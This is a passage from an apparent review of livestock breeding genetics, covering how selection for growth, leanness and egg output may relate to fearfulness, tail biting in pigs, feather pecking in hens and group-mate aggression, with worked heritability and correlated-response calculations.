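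The 2017 paper also notes that some ethicists object to breeding animals with dulled senses and few desires, which in the extreme would be "senseless, emotionless machines." Most people, however, assume that less fearful animals have better lives. Stress hormones help newborns survive and help animals resist infection and heat, so an animal with a weak stress response may suffer more from disease even if it suffers less from fear.

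The efficient pigs are far from that extreme, as they still froze nearly five times in ten minutes. But they were slow to approach new things, which may mean they were saving energy, wary or less curious. Reduced curiosity would be close to what the ethicists fear. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations with fear tests alone, and would also have to record how hard the animals work to explore, play or reach something they want.

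### Conclusions by species and selected trait

| Species | Selected trait | Effect on fear | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkeys | Body weight | Increased | Moderate: selected and control lines, but one selected line and a test that leg problems may affect |
| Quail | Body weight | Probably increases | Low: strong genetic correlations in one unusual cross |
| Pigs | Leanness | Unclear | Low: small experiments disagree, and the halothane gene confounds the field reports |
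| Pigs | Growth | Possibly decreases | Low: one genetic correlation, based on movement on a scale |
| Pigs | Feed efficiency | Slightly decreased, or unchanged | Moderate for lower activity, low for lower fear |
| Hens | Feed efficiency | Possibly decreased | Low: old comparisons, with activity as an alternative explanation |
| Hens | Egg number | Unknown | Low: breed comparisons with opposite results |

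Selection for body weight may well raise fear in turkeys and lower it in pigs, but the turkeys were tested on their backs and the pigs on a scale. None of these researchers bred separate lines for weight, leanness and efficiency from one stock and gave them all the same tests, so the effect of the selected trait can't be separated from the effects of the species and the test.

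## Tail biting in pigs

Grandin complained that the lean hybrids of the 1980s were excitable and also bit tails. In tail biting, one pig chews or bites another's tail, and the damage ranges from a scratch to the loss of the whole tail. *Prospects for the Analysis and Reduction of Damaging Behaviour in Group-Housed Livestock* (Canario, Bijma and colleagues, 2020) reports that the problem affects 30 to 70 percent of European pig farms. Unlike fearfulness, tail biting has a published genetic correlation with lean growth. But that estimate comes from one breed on one farm, and most later studies recorded the bitten pigs rather than the biters.

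### What counts as tail biting, and what causes it

In tail-in-mouth behavior, a pig takes hold of another pig's tail much as in tail biting but does no clinical damage, according to Brunberg, Rodenburg and colleagues (2016) in *Omnivores Going Astray*. Markland, Calderón Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Observations on the associations between damaging and aggressive behaviors*, counted even gentle chewing as tail biting, whereas other studies count only pigs that cause wounds.

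Ear biting is the same kind of behavior aimed at the ear, but a damaged ear is weaker evidence of biting. Markland and colleagues note that ear lesions also involve the pathogens associated with necrosis (tissue death). Tails can also become necrotic without biting. Necrosis may even encourage biting, because a pig with a sore tail may feel relief when another pig chews it.

*Tail biting in finishing pigs in Greek commercial farms* (Kakanis, Sossidou and colleagues, 2026) lists four forms of tail biting. In the two-stage form, a pig mouths a tail gently until the skin breaks, and the bleeding leads to more biting. In the sudden-forceful form, a pig bites hard without warning. In the obsessive form, a pig seeks out one tail after another, and some of these pigs spend 11 to 25 percent of their time doing so. In the epidemic form, a disturbance such as a feed failure sets off biting that spreads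 quickly. A study that records all four as one trait may combine behaviors with different genetic influences.

The main environmental cause of tail biting is a bare pen. Pigs in semi-natural conditions spend up to half their waking hours rooting and chewing in search of food, and in a bare pen the only things that move and change are other pigs. Many studies have found that straw reduces tail biting. Competition at the feeder makes it worse, and so does a low-protein diet on slatted floors. *Case control study on environmental nutritional and management based risk factors* compared 78 Finnish herds of undocked pigs and found that slatted floors in the piglet unit were a risk factor. The risk also varies within a building. Hermesch (2018) found in *Identification of genetic factors affecting tail biting in pigs* that staff treated more bitten pigs in pens close to the ventilation fans, where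 draughts were probably stronger.

### Biters and recipients

The tendency to bite tails and the tendency to be bitten are different genetic traits because different pigs express them. Wounds identify only the bitten pigs, so someone has to watch the pigs to find the biters. Brunberg, Jensen and colleagues (2013) did this for *Behavioural and Brain Gene Expression Profiling in Pigs during Tail Biting Outbreaks*. They marked 742 pigs with colored spray on a Finnish farm with a history of tail biting and watched each of 58 pens for at least an hour.

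Ordinary farm records contain very few biters. In one Australian herd that Hermesch examined, staff recorded removing 1,722 pigs because their tails had been bitten, but only 13 for biting.

Before any biting starts, future biters are often lighter than their pen mates and future recipients heavier, according to the 2016 review by Brunberg and colleagues. These roles are not fixed, and a pig that does not bite at one age may do so later. *Save the pig tail* warns that comparisons made after an outbreak cannot easily separate causes from effects. It cites one study that began before an outbreak, in which future biters received more aggression than other pigs and were chased more often.

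Breeds can also rank differently for biting and being bitten. Sinisalo and colleagues recorded 3,190 pigs on one farm, where 13.8 percent of Yorkshires and 10.0 percent of Landrace had been bitten. On the British farm described next, Landrace had slightly more biters than Large Whites, which are close relatives of the Yorkshire. The contrast is only suggestive because the farms were different.

### The Landrace estimate

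Breuer, Sutcliffe and colleagues (2005), in *Heritability of clinical tail-biting and its relation to performance traits*, spent 12 months identifying clinical tail biters on a commercial nucleus farm with a history of the problem. They noted each biter's breed, sex and relative size, then used the pedigrees of all the pigs on the farm to test whether biters tended to be related.

| | Landrace | Large White |
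|---|---|---|
| Incidence of tail biting | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| Heritability as a yes-or-no trait | 0.05 (standard error 0.02) | 0.00 |
| Heritability of liability | 0.27 | |
| Genetic correlation with lean growth | 0.27 | |
| Genetic correlation with backfat | -0.28 | |

The two heritabilities for Landrace describe the same data on different scales. Liability is an assumed continuous tendency behind a yes-or-no trait. Every pig has some liability to bite, but only those above a threshold become biters. Recording a pig as 0 or 1 discards most of the differences in liability, since a pig just below the threshold gets the same score as one that would never bite. The usual conversion is

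h² of liability = h² of the yes-or-no trait × p(1 - p) / z²

where p is the share of pigs that bite and z is the height of the standard normal curve at the threshold. With 3.5 percent biters, z is about 0.077 and the multiplier is about 5.7. That turns 0.05 into 0.28, which matches the published 0.27 apart from rounding. The low figure of 0.05 is therefore mostly due to how rare biters are. The inherited differences in liability are about as large, relative to the total variation, as those in many traits that breeders select on.

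Both genetic correlations are unfavorable, meaning that genes for faster lean growth and thinner backfat tend to go with genes for biting. The two findings are not independent, because breeders usually calculate lean growth partly from backfat. The estimates are also imprecise. Both were significant at the 5 percent level, which implies a standard error of no more than about 0.14. If the error was close to that limit, the true correlation with lean growth could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.5.

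The Large White pigs lived on the same farm as the other breed and bit almost as often, but their biting was not heritable. The study may have missed a low heritability in this breed. Without genetic variation in biting, selection for leanness cannot change it, and there is no genetic correlation to estimate. Breuer and colleagues concluded that past selection for production may have made pigs more likely to bite. Their estimates fit that conclusion in one of the two breeds, but a correlation in present-day pigs cannot show what selection did in earlier generations.

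Biting goes with genes for lean growth, even though future biters are often light for their pen. Both can be true because genetic and observed correlations can have opposite signs, as in the hypothetical herd of growing and fearful pigs. A pig with genes for rapid lean growth may have a strong appetite or a high need for protein. If stronger pigs keep it from the feeder, it will stay small and may also start biting. This explanation is speculative, and testing it would require feeding records for known biters.

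### Other evidence linking biting to leanness

According to the 2016 review by Brunberg and colleagues, a farm survey by Moinard and colleagues (2003) found that the risk of tail biting was 1.5 times lower for each additional millimeter of backfat. This agrees with the Landrace result, but the survey compared farms, and farms with leaner pigs may also differ in breed, feed, slaughter weight and staffing. The same survey found more sows per worker on farms with tail biting (89) than on farms without it (71). According to a risk-assessment tool from the University of Bristol, this difference might be due to the type of farm. The association with backfat could also be due to farm type.

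Some pigs neither bite nor are bitten when others in their pen are biting tails. Researchers call these pigs "neutral." Brunberg and colleagues first compared gene activity in the brains of biters, bitten pigs and neutral pigs. Only 3 genes differed in activity between biters and bitten pigs, but 37 differed between biters and neutral pigs, and 135 between bitten pigs and neutral pigs. Nineteen genes distinguished neutral pigs from both other groups.

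In the 2013 study, Brunberg and colleagues added control pigs from pens without an outbreak. If uninvolved pigs had unusual gene activity only because they had not taken part in biting, the control pigs should have resembled them. Instead, the activity of 18 of the 19 genes again set the uninvolved pigs apart, this time from the controls. The researchers concluded that these differences were connected with why the pigs stayed uninvolved, not with the effects of staying uninvolved.

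The behavior of the uninvolved pigs supports this idea. They nosed other pigs' bellies about a third as often as control pigs did, but they bit the pen bars almost five times as often. They seem to have had the same urge to chew but directed it at the pen.

One of the 18 genes, PDK4, affects fatness in pigs and was more active in the uninvolved animals. Brunberg and colleagues suggest that selection for production has made pigs more likely to direct abnormal behavior at each other, whether as biters, recipients or both. The evidence is weak. After discarding poor samples, the researchers had three matched pairs of pigs for one brain region and four for the other. Both comparisons used the same uninvolved pigs, so anything peculiar about those few animals would have affected both results. PDK4 activity in the brain is also not a measure of backfat, and *Omics Application in Animal Science*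 mentions the gene as a possible marker of heat stress.

### Studies of bitten pigs

The data that appear to contradict the Landrace estimate come from pigs that were bitten. Hermesch and Guy (2018) used medication records from Australian Large White pigs and found no significant genetic link between tail biting and production. Hermesch's 2018 report gives detailed results for what appears to be the same herd. It combines records of 459 pigs that staff had treated for tail bites with growth and backfat records from 12,051 pigs.

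The largest study of the question is *Genetic parameters of being a tail-biting recipient in pigs*, in which Reda, Aldridge and colleagues (2025) analyzed 13,458 pigs from six lines on one Australian farm. Staff checked tails weekly from weaning to about 147 days of age and scored them again at the final performance test. They found bitten tails on 4.4 percent of pigs in the weekly checks and 2.7 percent at the final test.

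| Study and trait | Genetic correlation with growth | Genetic correlation with backfat |
|---|---|---|
| Breuer and colleagues, biters (Landrace) | 0.27 (lean growth) | -0.28 |
| Hermesch, treated recipients | 0.13 ± 0.15 | -0.08 ± 0.15 |
| Reda and colleagues, weekly checks | -0.07 ± 0.06 | 0.02 ± 0.07 |
| Reda and colleagues, final test | -0.09 ± 0.08 | 0.08 ± 0.08 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors. Hermesch's standard errors are so large that the results are compatible with correlations as strong as those in Landrace. The estimates from Reda and colleagues are much more precise, and for recipients they make a correlation of 0.27 with growth or -0.28 with backfat very unlikely. The study did find a correlation of -0.20 ± 0.09 between tail damage at the final test and muscle depth, so pigs with genes for deeper muscle may have been bitten slightly less. But this was one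 of six correlations with production traits, and the corresponding correlation from the weekly checks was 0.01.

Reda and colleagues conclude that current selection for productivity does not affect the prevalence of bitten pigs, but their correlations cannot show this. The genetic correlation between growth and being bitten indicates whether genes for growth make a pig more likely to be bitten, but the number of bitten pigs also depends on how many pigs bite. If selection doubled the number of biters in a herd, and these biters attacked whichever tail was nearest, many more pigs would have wounds. Fast and slow growers would still be bitten equally often, so the genetic correlation would be zero.

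The studies of bitten pigs therefore do not refute Breuer and colleagues' findings. The pigs in the larger study also had docked tails, which can hide biting, and Hermesch's pigs were Large Whites, the breed in which biting was not heritable on the British farm. Hermesch likewise considers the two sets of results not directly comparable, because one concerns biters and the other concerns bitten pigs.

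The recipient studies could count against the Landrace estimate if many of the same genes make a pig both bite and get bitten, as the work on uninvolved pigs suggests. Any genetic link between lean growth and biting should then extend to being bitten, so a correlation near zero in 13,458 pigs would be evidence against a strong link with biting. The strength of this evidence depends on the genetic correlation between biting and being bitten, which none of these studies estimated.

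The heritability of being bitten is low, but the estimate depends on the statistical model. In the weekly data of Reda and colleagues, it was 0.13, and fell to 0.05 when they allowed for the environment that littermates share. Hermesch's final estimates ranged from 0.04 to 0.12 with linear models, but were 0.25 and 0.32 with logistic models, which are designed for yes-or-no traits. Hermesch also concluded that heritability should be lower on the liability scale than on the yes-or-no scale, but this conversion used the position of the threshold instead of the height of the curve. With the correct value, a heritability of 0.04 becomes about 0.2 on the liability scale, and 0.09 becomes about 0.4.

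Breeders have some scope to reduce tail damage through selection, even though its heritability is low. Hegedűs, Galoro Leite and colleagues (2025) analyzed 33,329 pigs from six lines on 13 nucleus farms in Norway, Germany and Canada in *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs*. Technicians scored each pig's tail and ears from 0 to 3 at about five months of age, without distinguishing bites from necrosis. Heritabilities ranged from 0.04 to 0.06 across the damage scores. The genetic correlation between tail and ear damage was 0.41 to 0.45, so genetic risk for one only moderately predicts genetic risk for the other.

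The researchers then predicted the effect of keeping only the 5 percent of pigs with the best breeding values. Selecting on the tail score would reduce tail damage by 0.54 genetic standard deviations per generation. Selecting on the sum of the tail and ear scores would reduce it by 0.61, because the sum predicts breeding values more accurately and correlates strongly with tail damage. At a heritability of 0.046, one genetic standard deviation is only about a fifth of an observed standard deviation, so even the larger reduction is only about 0.13 observed standard deviations.

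Heritabilities within single lines ranged from 0.00 to 0.10, so some lines would respond to selection much better than others. Hegedűs and colleagues compared ways to score damage and did not test whether lean growth causes biting. The prediction also covers only the genes of the bitten pig. If biters turn from resistant pigs to others, the herd as a whole will gain less.

In the Greek study, Kakanis and colleagues followed 56 docked pigs in eight pens on one farm, from about 25 to 100 kg, and found that faster-growing pigs had worse tail lesions. Pigs with undamaged tails grew 680 grams per day on average, those with mild lesions 742 grams and those with severe lesions 761 grams. For every extra 100 grams of daily growth, the odds of a worse lesion score were 1.73 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 1.06 to 2.82). The researchers suggest that fast growers spend longer at the feeder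 with their tails exposed.

This is an observed correlation, not a genetic one, and it concerns the recipients of bites. The statistical model also did not account for pen, so a single pen with good growth and one frequent biter could have influenced the result. Other studies found the opposite pattern. Recipients on Sinisalo's farm grew about 33 grams per day less than other pigs, and Hermesch found a weak negative correlation between growth and treatment for bites. Both patterns could be real, because fast growers may be more likely to receive the first bites, and severe wounds may then slow their growth.

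### How fast could selection increase biting?

The formula for correlated response gives a sense of what the Landrace estimates would mean if they were correct. Suppose a breeder selects on lean growth with an intensity of 1, which corresponds to keeping roughly the best 38 percent of pigs. The heritability of lean growth is assumed to be 0.35. The heritability of liability to bite is 0.27, and the genetic correlation between the two is also 0.27. With liability measured in standard deviations, the change per generation is

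CR = 1 × √0.35 × √0.27 × 0.27 × 1 = 0.083

At the start, 3.5 percent of pigs bite, which puts the threshold 1.81 standard deviations above the average liability. After ten generations, the average has risen by 0.83, so the threshold is only 0.98 standard deviations above it. About 16 percent of pigs would then be biters. The result depends heavily on the genetic correlation:

| Genetic correlation | Rise in liability per generation | Biters after 5 generations | Biters after 10 generations |
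|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.031 | 4.9% | 6.6% |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 8.1% | 16% |
| 0.50 | 0.154 | 15% | 39% |

Selection on lean growth will not change tail biting, however long it continues, if the correlation between them is zero or if biting is not heritable, as in the Large Whites. The uncertainty in the Landrace correlation alone means the effect could range from none to a serious welfare problem.

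The assumed heritability of lean growth matters less. Estimates for ordinary growth rate range from 0.22 in Hermesch's data to 0.59 in the simplest model used by Reda and colleagues. With those two values, the formula gives 12 and 23 percent biters after ten generations, instead of 16.

The example also assumes that liability is normally distributed and that the heritabilities and the genetic correlation stay constant, although selection tends to change them. It assumes that breeders do not cull biters or their relatives, because culling would counteract the increase. The pens are also assumed to stay the same, because more straw would raise the threshold and a more crowded feeder would lower it.

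The calculation assumes that each pig bites independently, but pigs may copy one another and a bleeding tail attracts more bites. A modest rise in liability could therefore cause more outbreaks than calculated. The 16 percent refers to biters. The share of pigs with damaged tails could be higher or lower, because one biter can wound many pigs and several biters can attack the same pig.

If the same parameters had also applied during the previous ten generations, only about 0.4 percent of pigs would have been biters at the start of that period. Tail biting was already enough of a problem in the 1960s that van Putten investigated it in fattening pigs, so it predates the lean hybrids of the 1980s. It is hard to check whether it was that much rarer, because most pig farmers still did not routinely monitor tail biting in 2018, according to Hermesch.

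## Feather pecking in laying hens

Researchers who study feather pecking have more often observed the birds that peck, whereas most of the large tail-biting studies recorded only the bitten pigs. A Danish team also bred one line of hens that peck a lot and another that peck little. The genetics of feather pecking is therefore clearer than that of tail biting, but studies disagree on how pecking relates to egg production. One study linked genes for pecking to higher egg production, while another, on hens from the same stock, found that the high-pecking line produced less.

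### Kinds of pecking

In feather pecking, a hen pecks at another bird's plumage without aggression. Gentle pecking is light and repetitive and does little damage. Severe pecking is forceful and may pull feathers out, and the recipient usually moves away or fights back. An aggressive peck is a single vigorous strike, usually at the head, which forces the other bird to flee or fight.

Researchers use "cannibalism" in different ways. Kjaer, Sørensen and Su (2001), in *Divergent selection on feather pecking behaviour in laying hens (Gallus gallus domesticus)*, use it for pecking that damages skin or muscle, whereas Brinker, Bijma and colleagues (2014), in *Plumage condition in laying hens*, use it only for pecking that kills. Cannibalism often follows severe feather pecking, but hens may also attack the vent of a bird with intact plumage. A study that counts only injuries or deaths may therefore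 group several behaviors together.

Feather pecking occurred in 86 percent of flocks in one British survey that Brunberg and colleagues cite. Most young birds take part in gentle pecking, which declines with age. Severe pecking increases with age, but only a few hens do it.

Feather pecking is usually explained as misdirected foraging. Red junglefowl in a zoo spent more than 60 percent of their time pecking and exploring, while a hen in a bare house can eat her ration quickly and then has little to peck at except other hens. In many experiments, finely ground feed, extra fiber or material to peck at reduced or delayed feather pecking. But none of these measures reliably prevents it, and hens in the same pen differ greatly in how much they peck.

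### The Danish high and low lines

In 1996, Kjaer and his co-workers began with 123 White Leghorn hens from a flock that had bred at random since 1970. They filmed the hens in groups and counted bouts of feather pecking, where a bout is a series of pecks at one part of one bird. Gentle peckers deliver many pecks per bout, so counting single pecks would have favored them over severe peckers.

From these counts and the pedigree, the researchers estimated a breeding value for each hen and 25 of the hens' brothers. The 30 hens and 10 cocks with the highest values founded the high line, and those with the lowest founded the low line. In later generations, they chose 30 hens and 8 cocks per line from roughly 200 hens and 55 cocks. The researchers raised the two lines together on the floor and filmed them in mixed groups, so differences in surroundings do not explain the results.

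| Measure | Low line | High line |
|---|---|---|
| Feather-pecking bouts per hen per hour, generation 2 | 1.37 | 3.10 |
| Feather-pecking bouts per hen per hour, generation 3 | 0.63 | 4.56 |
| Hens seen feather pecking in three hours, generation 3 | 49% | 75% |
| Aggressive bouts per hen per hour, generation 3 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Body weight, generation 3 | 1,371 g | 1,435 g |

The high and low feather-pecking lines differed significantly by the second generation, even though a handling error in the first had forced the researchers to use cocks from the control line. Feather pecking rose by about 1.0 bout per generation in the high line but fell by only 0.3 in the low line, partly because hens that hardly peck cannot peck much less. Aggressive pecking did not change, which is good evidence that it has different causes from feather pecking.

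Kjaer and colleagues estimated a realized heritability of 0.20 using a statistical model of the pedigree and pecking records. Campo and Carnicer's figure for tonic immobility did not come from such a model. Su, Kjaer and Sørensen (2005) later analyzed the first five generations in *Variance Components and Selection Response for Feather-Pecking Behavior in Laying Hens* and obtained heritabilities of 0.11 to 0.17. Feather pecking is moderately heritable at most by both estimates, but selection can still change it quickly.

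The experiment had only one line in each direction. Genetic drift is a poor explanation for the difference in pecking, because the lines diverged in the intended direction and still differed after eleven generations. Drift is a much better explanation for differences in unselected traits, such as body weight. Hens in the high line were heavier, although an earlier study by two of the same researchers had led them to expect lighter ones.

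Many genes seem to influence feather pecking. In *A genome-wide association study in a large F2-cross of laying hens*, Lutz, Stratz and colleagues (2017) compared the genomes of 817 hens from a cross between the two lines and found no single marker that reached genome-wide significance for the behavior.

### Peckers, recipients and plumage color

Breeding directly against feather pecking takes hours of observation per pen, so Rodenburg, in *The effects of selection on low mortality and brooding*, sees limited scope for it in commercial programs. Scoring plumage damage is much quicker, but it identifies the hens that are pecked rather than those that peck. Wound scores in pigs have the same limitation.

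Brinker and her co-workers estimated the effect of a hen's own genes on her plumage and the effect of her cage mates' genes, which geneticists call an indirect genetic effect. They used records of 12,192 hens with intact beaks from two White Leghorn lines. The hens lived in cages of four, and the researchers scored the surviving birds' feathers at 40 weeks. The cage mates' genes accounted for 70 to 94 percent of the heritable variation. A breeder who selects hens only for their own feathers will therefore miss most of that variation.

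Most studies have found that the tendency to be pecked has a heritability close to zero, but plumage color can affect a bird's risk. In the cross of junglefowl and White Leghorns that linked the gene PMEL17 to the risk of being pecked, pigmented birds suffered more than white ones, especially when pigmented birds were common in the flock. Brunberg and colleagues also suggest that a rare color may attract more pecks because it stands out. This conflicts with the greater risk to pigmented birds when they were common, and the effect may depend on the flock. The PMEL17 finding is consistent with the near-zero heritabilities from White Leghorn flocks, because birds that are all white do not differ in color.

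### Do better layers peck more?

In 2014, Jörn Bennewitz and co-workers at the University of Hohenheim estimated a genetic correlation of 0.50 between feather pecking and egg production. They used 910 hens from a cross between the Danish high and low feather-pecking lines, made after ten generations of selection. If the estimate is right, selecting for egg production also increases pecking, and selecting against pecking reduces egg production.

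Sources disagree on the sign of this correlation. *Selection on beak shape to reduce feather pecking in laying hens*, an article on the website of the breeding company Lohmann, gives it as -0.5. Lutz (2016), in *Genetic Analyses of Feather Pecking and related Behavior Traits of Laying Hens*, a thesis that Bennewitz supervised, says it is positive and warns that breeding against pecking could slow progress in egg number. Brunberg and her co-authors also report a positive correlation. The Lohmann article introduces the figure with "unfortunately," which makes sense only if the correlation is unfavorable, so the minus sign is probably a mistake.

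The formula for correlated response shows what 0.50 would mean for a breeder. Suppose the heritability is 0.14 for pecking, as in one analysis of the cross, and 0.2 for egg number, which is an assumption. With a selection intensity of 1 on egg number, the change in pecking per generation is

CR = 1 × √0.2 × √0.14 × 0.50 × 1 = 0.084

standard deviations. That is almost the same rate as the Landrace estimates gave for tail biting. The conflict would still be manageable if breeders recorded both traits. At a correlation of 0.50, only a quarter of the genetic variation in pecking is shared with egg number. A breeder who knew every bird's true genetic values could hold egg number constant and still achieve about 87 percent of the possible reduction in pecking.

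The Danish lines gave the opposite result. In *Divergent selection on feather pecking behavior in laying hens has caused differences*, Su, Kjaer and Sørensen (2006) compared the fifth generation with a control line over four weeks, when the hens were about 40 to 46 weeks old.

| Measure | Low line | High line |
|---|---|---|
| Total egg mass per hen | 1,223 g | 1,132 g |
| Average egg weight | 59.2 g | 60.7 g |
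| Plumage score (higher is better) | 16.9 | 11.6 |

The low line produced 8 percent more egg mass and had lower residual feed intake, with the control line intermediate. The abstract gives 24.4 eggs per hen in the low line and 18.3 in the high line, but the egg mass and egg weight imply about 21 for the low line. The low line still laid more eggs, although they were slightly smaller.

Better plumage helps explain the low line's feed efficiency, because a hen with bare skin loses more heat. Hens ate 1.73 grams less feed per day for each additional point on the plumage score. Differences in plumage accounted for 60 percent of the gap between the lines in feed needed for body maintenance. The high line's greater activity may explain some of the rest.

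Other crosses provide only a little more evidence. In the cross of junglefowl and White Leghorns, female peckers started laying earlier than other females, and male peckers had more body fat than other males. Buitenhuis, Rodenburg and colleagues (2003), in *Mapping Quantitative Trait Loci Affecting Feather Pecking Behavior and Stress Response*, studied 630 hens from a cross between two commercial lines. Buitenhuis and other co-workers also reported a strong genetic correlation between severe pecking and the immune response to a foreign protein. Pecking may therefore be related to several bodily functions, but an immune response does not indicate how many eggs a hen will lay.

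### How the egg results could conflict

Population differences cannot be the whole explanation, because the hens in the 2014 study descended from the same Danish lines that Su and co-workers tested. But a comparison of lines measures something different from a genetic correlation in a cross.

Drift may have made the low line better at laying, even if the genes that increase pecking also tend to increase egg number. In the second generation of a cross, genes on different chromosomes separate, so a difference in laying caused by drift is no longer correlated with pecking. The control line's middle position is weak evidence against drift, because with three lines, chance alone would put the control in the middle a third to half of the time.

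Damage to the recipients could also explain the conflict. A hen that loses her feathers may lay less because she is cold, injured or stressed. In the earlier Danish generations, each cage held hens of only one line, and the large gap in plumage suggests this was still true in the fifth. High-line hens would then have lived with frequent peckers, and their low output could result from being pecked. In the cross, peckers shared pens with other hens, so other hens bore some of the damage.

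When researchers count eggs also matters. Commercial hens typically develop severe pecking at around 20 weeks, near the start of laying, but cocks do not. In an experiment by Hughes, estrogen and progesterone together greatly increased pecking in young hens, and testosterone prevented the usual rise at the start of laying. Hens that mature early might therefore also begin to peck early. These hens would have an advantage in an egg count that starts with the first egg, but little advantage in a four-week count at 40 weeks. Early maturity would then make pecking correlate positively with total egg number, but not with the measure that Su and co-workers used.

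Finally, the egg correlation of 0.50 may be inaccurate because it could be sensitive to the choice of statistical model. Many hens have a pecking count of zero and a few have very high counts, so the result depends heavily on how the model treats these extremes. The same 2014 analysis put the genetic correlation between feather pecking and aggressive pecking at 0.81, according to the Lohmann article, but Lutz analyzed the same cross with a different model and got 0.20, with a standard error of 0.26.

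The evidence is therefore too weak to say whether selection for eggs has increased feather pecking in hens. The positive estimate comes from one unusual cross, and the contrary result from a single pair of lines. A better test would select several lines for egg number, keep control lines from the same stock, and observe feather pecking in each line. None of the studies above did this.

### Pecking and fear

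Selection for output could change feather pecking indirectly if it changes fearfulness and fearful hens peck more. Rodenburg, Buitenhuis and colleagues (2004), in *Genetic and phenotypic correlations between feather pecking and open-field response*, found a genetic correlation of -0.65 between activity in an open-field test at a young age and pecking in adulthood. If low activity in this test reflects fear, fearful chicks are more likely to become peckers. In an older comparison of two other lines, birds from the line that pecked less were also more active in the open field.

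Studies of the Danish lines and their descendants do not support this.

| Birds | Fear measure | Relation to feather pecking |
|---|---|---|
| Hens studied by Rodenburg and colleagues | Open-field activity when young | Genetic correlation -0.65 |
| Cross of the Danish lines | Open-field steps as chicks | Genetic correlation 0.03 ± 0.32 |
| Cross of the Danish lines | Tonic immobility as chicks | Genetic correlation 0.27 ± 0.35 |
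| Danish high and low lines | Various fear tests | No difference in one study, less fear in the high line in another |

Reviews sometimes cite the tonic immobility result as evidence that fear and pecking are linked. Brunberg et al. give the correlation as 0.20, but in Lutz's thesis that figure is for aggressive pecking. The correlation for feather pecking is 0.27, with a standard error of 0.35, so it could easily be zero. Its direction is also uncertain. According to the thesis, chicks scored 1 if they got up within three minutes, so a positive correlation would mean that less fearful chicks pecked more, but the average scores and durations in the thesis fit the reverse coding.

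Tonic immobility would be a poor selection tool even if the estimate were exact. Lutz calculated that breeding from the better half of chicks in this test would reduce pecking by 0.83 bouts per seven hours of observation each generation, compared with 3.29 if the better half were selected on pecking itself.

As in the pig experiments, differences in activity may explain the conflicting open-field results. High-line hens move around more than low-line hens even in their home pen, so they may look less fearful in an open field whether or not they are.

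Stress hormones, like fear, are not consistently related to feather pecking. In two lines that were selected for production but also differed in pecking, the high-pecking hens had less corticosterone, the bird equivalent of cortisol. In lines selected for pecking itself, birds from the high-pecking line released more corticosterone after restraint. A breeder could not use fear or stress hormones to predict how pecking would change.

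### Feather eating as a possible cause

Hens that peck a lot also tend to eat feathers. Lutz and co-workers first measured the activity of hens from the Danish cross with electronic leg tags. When the hens were about 19 weeks old, the researchers put them in single cages and offered each one ten feathers a day for ten days. At 27 weeks, they observed the hens' pecking in groups. The average hen ate 62 of the 100 feathers. In the same analysis, heritability was 0.36 for feather eating and 0.20 for pecking.

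They then fitted a structural equation model, in which one trait can directly affect another. In simplified form, its equation for pecking was

pecking = a × feather eating + b × activity + hatch + genes + other influences

The researchers transformed the data to reduce skew and estimated a at 0.258 (standard error 0.02) and b at 0.046 (0.01). According to the model, hens that eat more feathers peck more, while activity has a smaller effect.

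In *Uncovering causal relationships between feather pecking and related behaviours*, Bennewitz, Kjaer and colleagues (2024) conclude from this work that feather eating is a primary cause of pecking. The model cannot establish that by itself, because the researchers chose the direction of cause in advance and did not compare it with alternatives. Pecking may also lead to feather eating, if hens that pull out feathers develop a taste for them. The researchers tested feather eating eight weeks before pecking, but this helps only a little because some hens had probably been pecking before the test. The model also assumes that the unexplained influences on the traits are unrelated. If a digestive problem made a hen both eat feathers and peck, this would appear in the model as an effect of eating on pecking.

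The genetic evidence is weaker still, because the genetic correlation between pecking and feather eating is only 0.17, with a standard error of 0.24. The 2024 article also gives the genetic correlation between pecking and activity as 0.47, but in the thesis 0.47 is the correlation between feather eating and activity, and the correlation between pecking and activity is 0.04.

Feeding experiments are better evidence of cause because the researchers change what the hens eat. Adding feathers to the diet seemed to reduce pecking. Birds on low-fiber diets ate more paper and feathers than birds on higher-fiber, oat-based diets, and Lutz notes that feathers have almost no nutritional value. Hens may therefore eat feathers for the bulk their feed lacks.

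Bennewitz and co-authors treat feather eating and foraging as competing explanations for feather pecking. They found no heritability for the time chicks spent walking and pecking at litter, and this time had almost no effect on later feather pecking. But searching for something fibrous to eat is a form of foraging. In another study, young hens that foraged more were more likely to peck feathers as adults. This is evidence against the idea that hens peck because they forage too little, but it fits the idea that some hens have a stronger urge to search for food.

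Diet could also connect pecking to egg output. A shortage of protein, amino acids or minerals can set off severe pecking within days, and the pecking usually stops soon after the diet improves. Farmers feed the whole flock for the average hen's needs, so hens that lay more may run short of nutrients. If that is why good layers peck, the genetic correlation between egg output and pecking should be positive on a diet low in these nutrients and shrink on a richer one. Researchers could test this by splitting each family of hens between the two diets and recording eggs and pecking.

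## Aggression and competition between group mates

Aggression, in which an animal threatens, strikes or fights another, can benefit the aggressor, whereas feather pecking has little obvious benefit for the hen that does it. A hen that keeps her cage mates away from the feed may eat more and lay more eggs, and a breeder who selects her for those eggs may get more aggressive hens in the next generation. Whether this happens depends partly on how breeders house the animals they compare.

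### How group mates affect an animal's record

Griffing proposed a model of this problem in 1967, and Muir, Bijma and others later applied it to livestock. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, review the theory and the experiments. In simplified form, the model is

P = D + (sum of S over all group mates) + E

- P is the animal's record, such as a hen's number of eggs.
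- D is her direct effect: the effect of her genes on her own record.
- S is a group mate's indirect effect: the effect of that mate's genes on her record.
- E is everything that is not inherited, including the mates' non-genetic influence.

A hen's own S is missing from her record. It appears in her mates' records instead, once for each mate. In a group of n animals, the full effect of one animal's genes on the group's output is therefore

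total breeding value = D + (n - 1) × S

Suppose a hen in a cage of four has genes that raise her own output by 10 eggs and lower that of each of her three cage mates by 5. Her total breeding value is 10 + 3 × (-5) = -5. She has the best record in the cage, so a breeder who selects on individual records will choose her, although her genes lower the cage total by 5 eggs.

The table shows how many eggs are gained or lost as such hens become more common, compared with a cage of four peaceful hens.

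| Aggressive hens in the cage | Each aggressive hen | Each peaceful hen | Cage total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +10 | -5 | -5 |
| 2 | +5 | -10 | -10 |
| 3 | 0 | -15 | -15 |
| 4 | -5 | | -20 |

In every mixed cage, an aggressive hen lays 15 more eggs than a peaceful one, so the breeder keeps selecting aggressive hens. Once all the hens are aggressive, each lays 5 fewer eggs than the original peaceful hens did.

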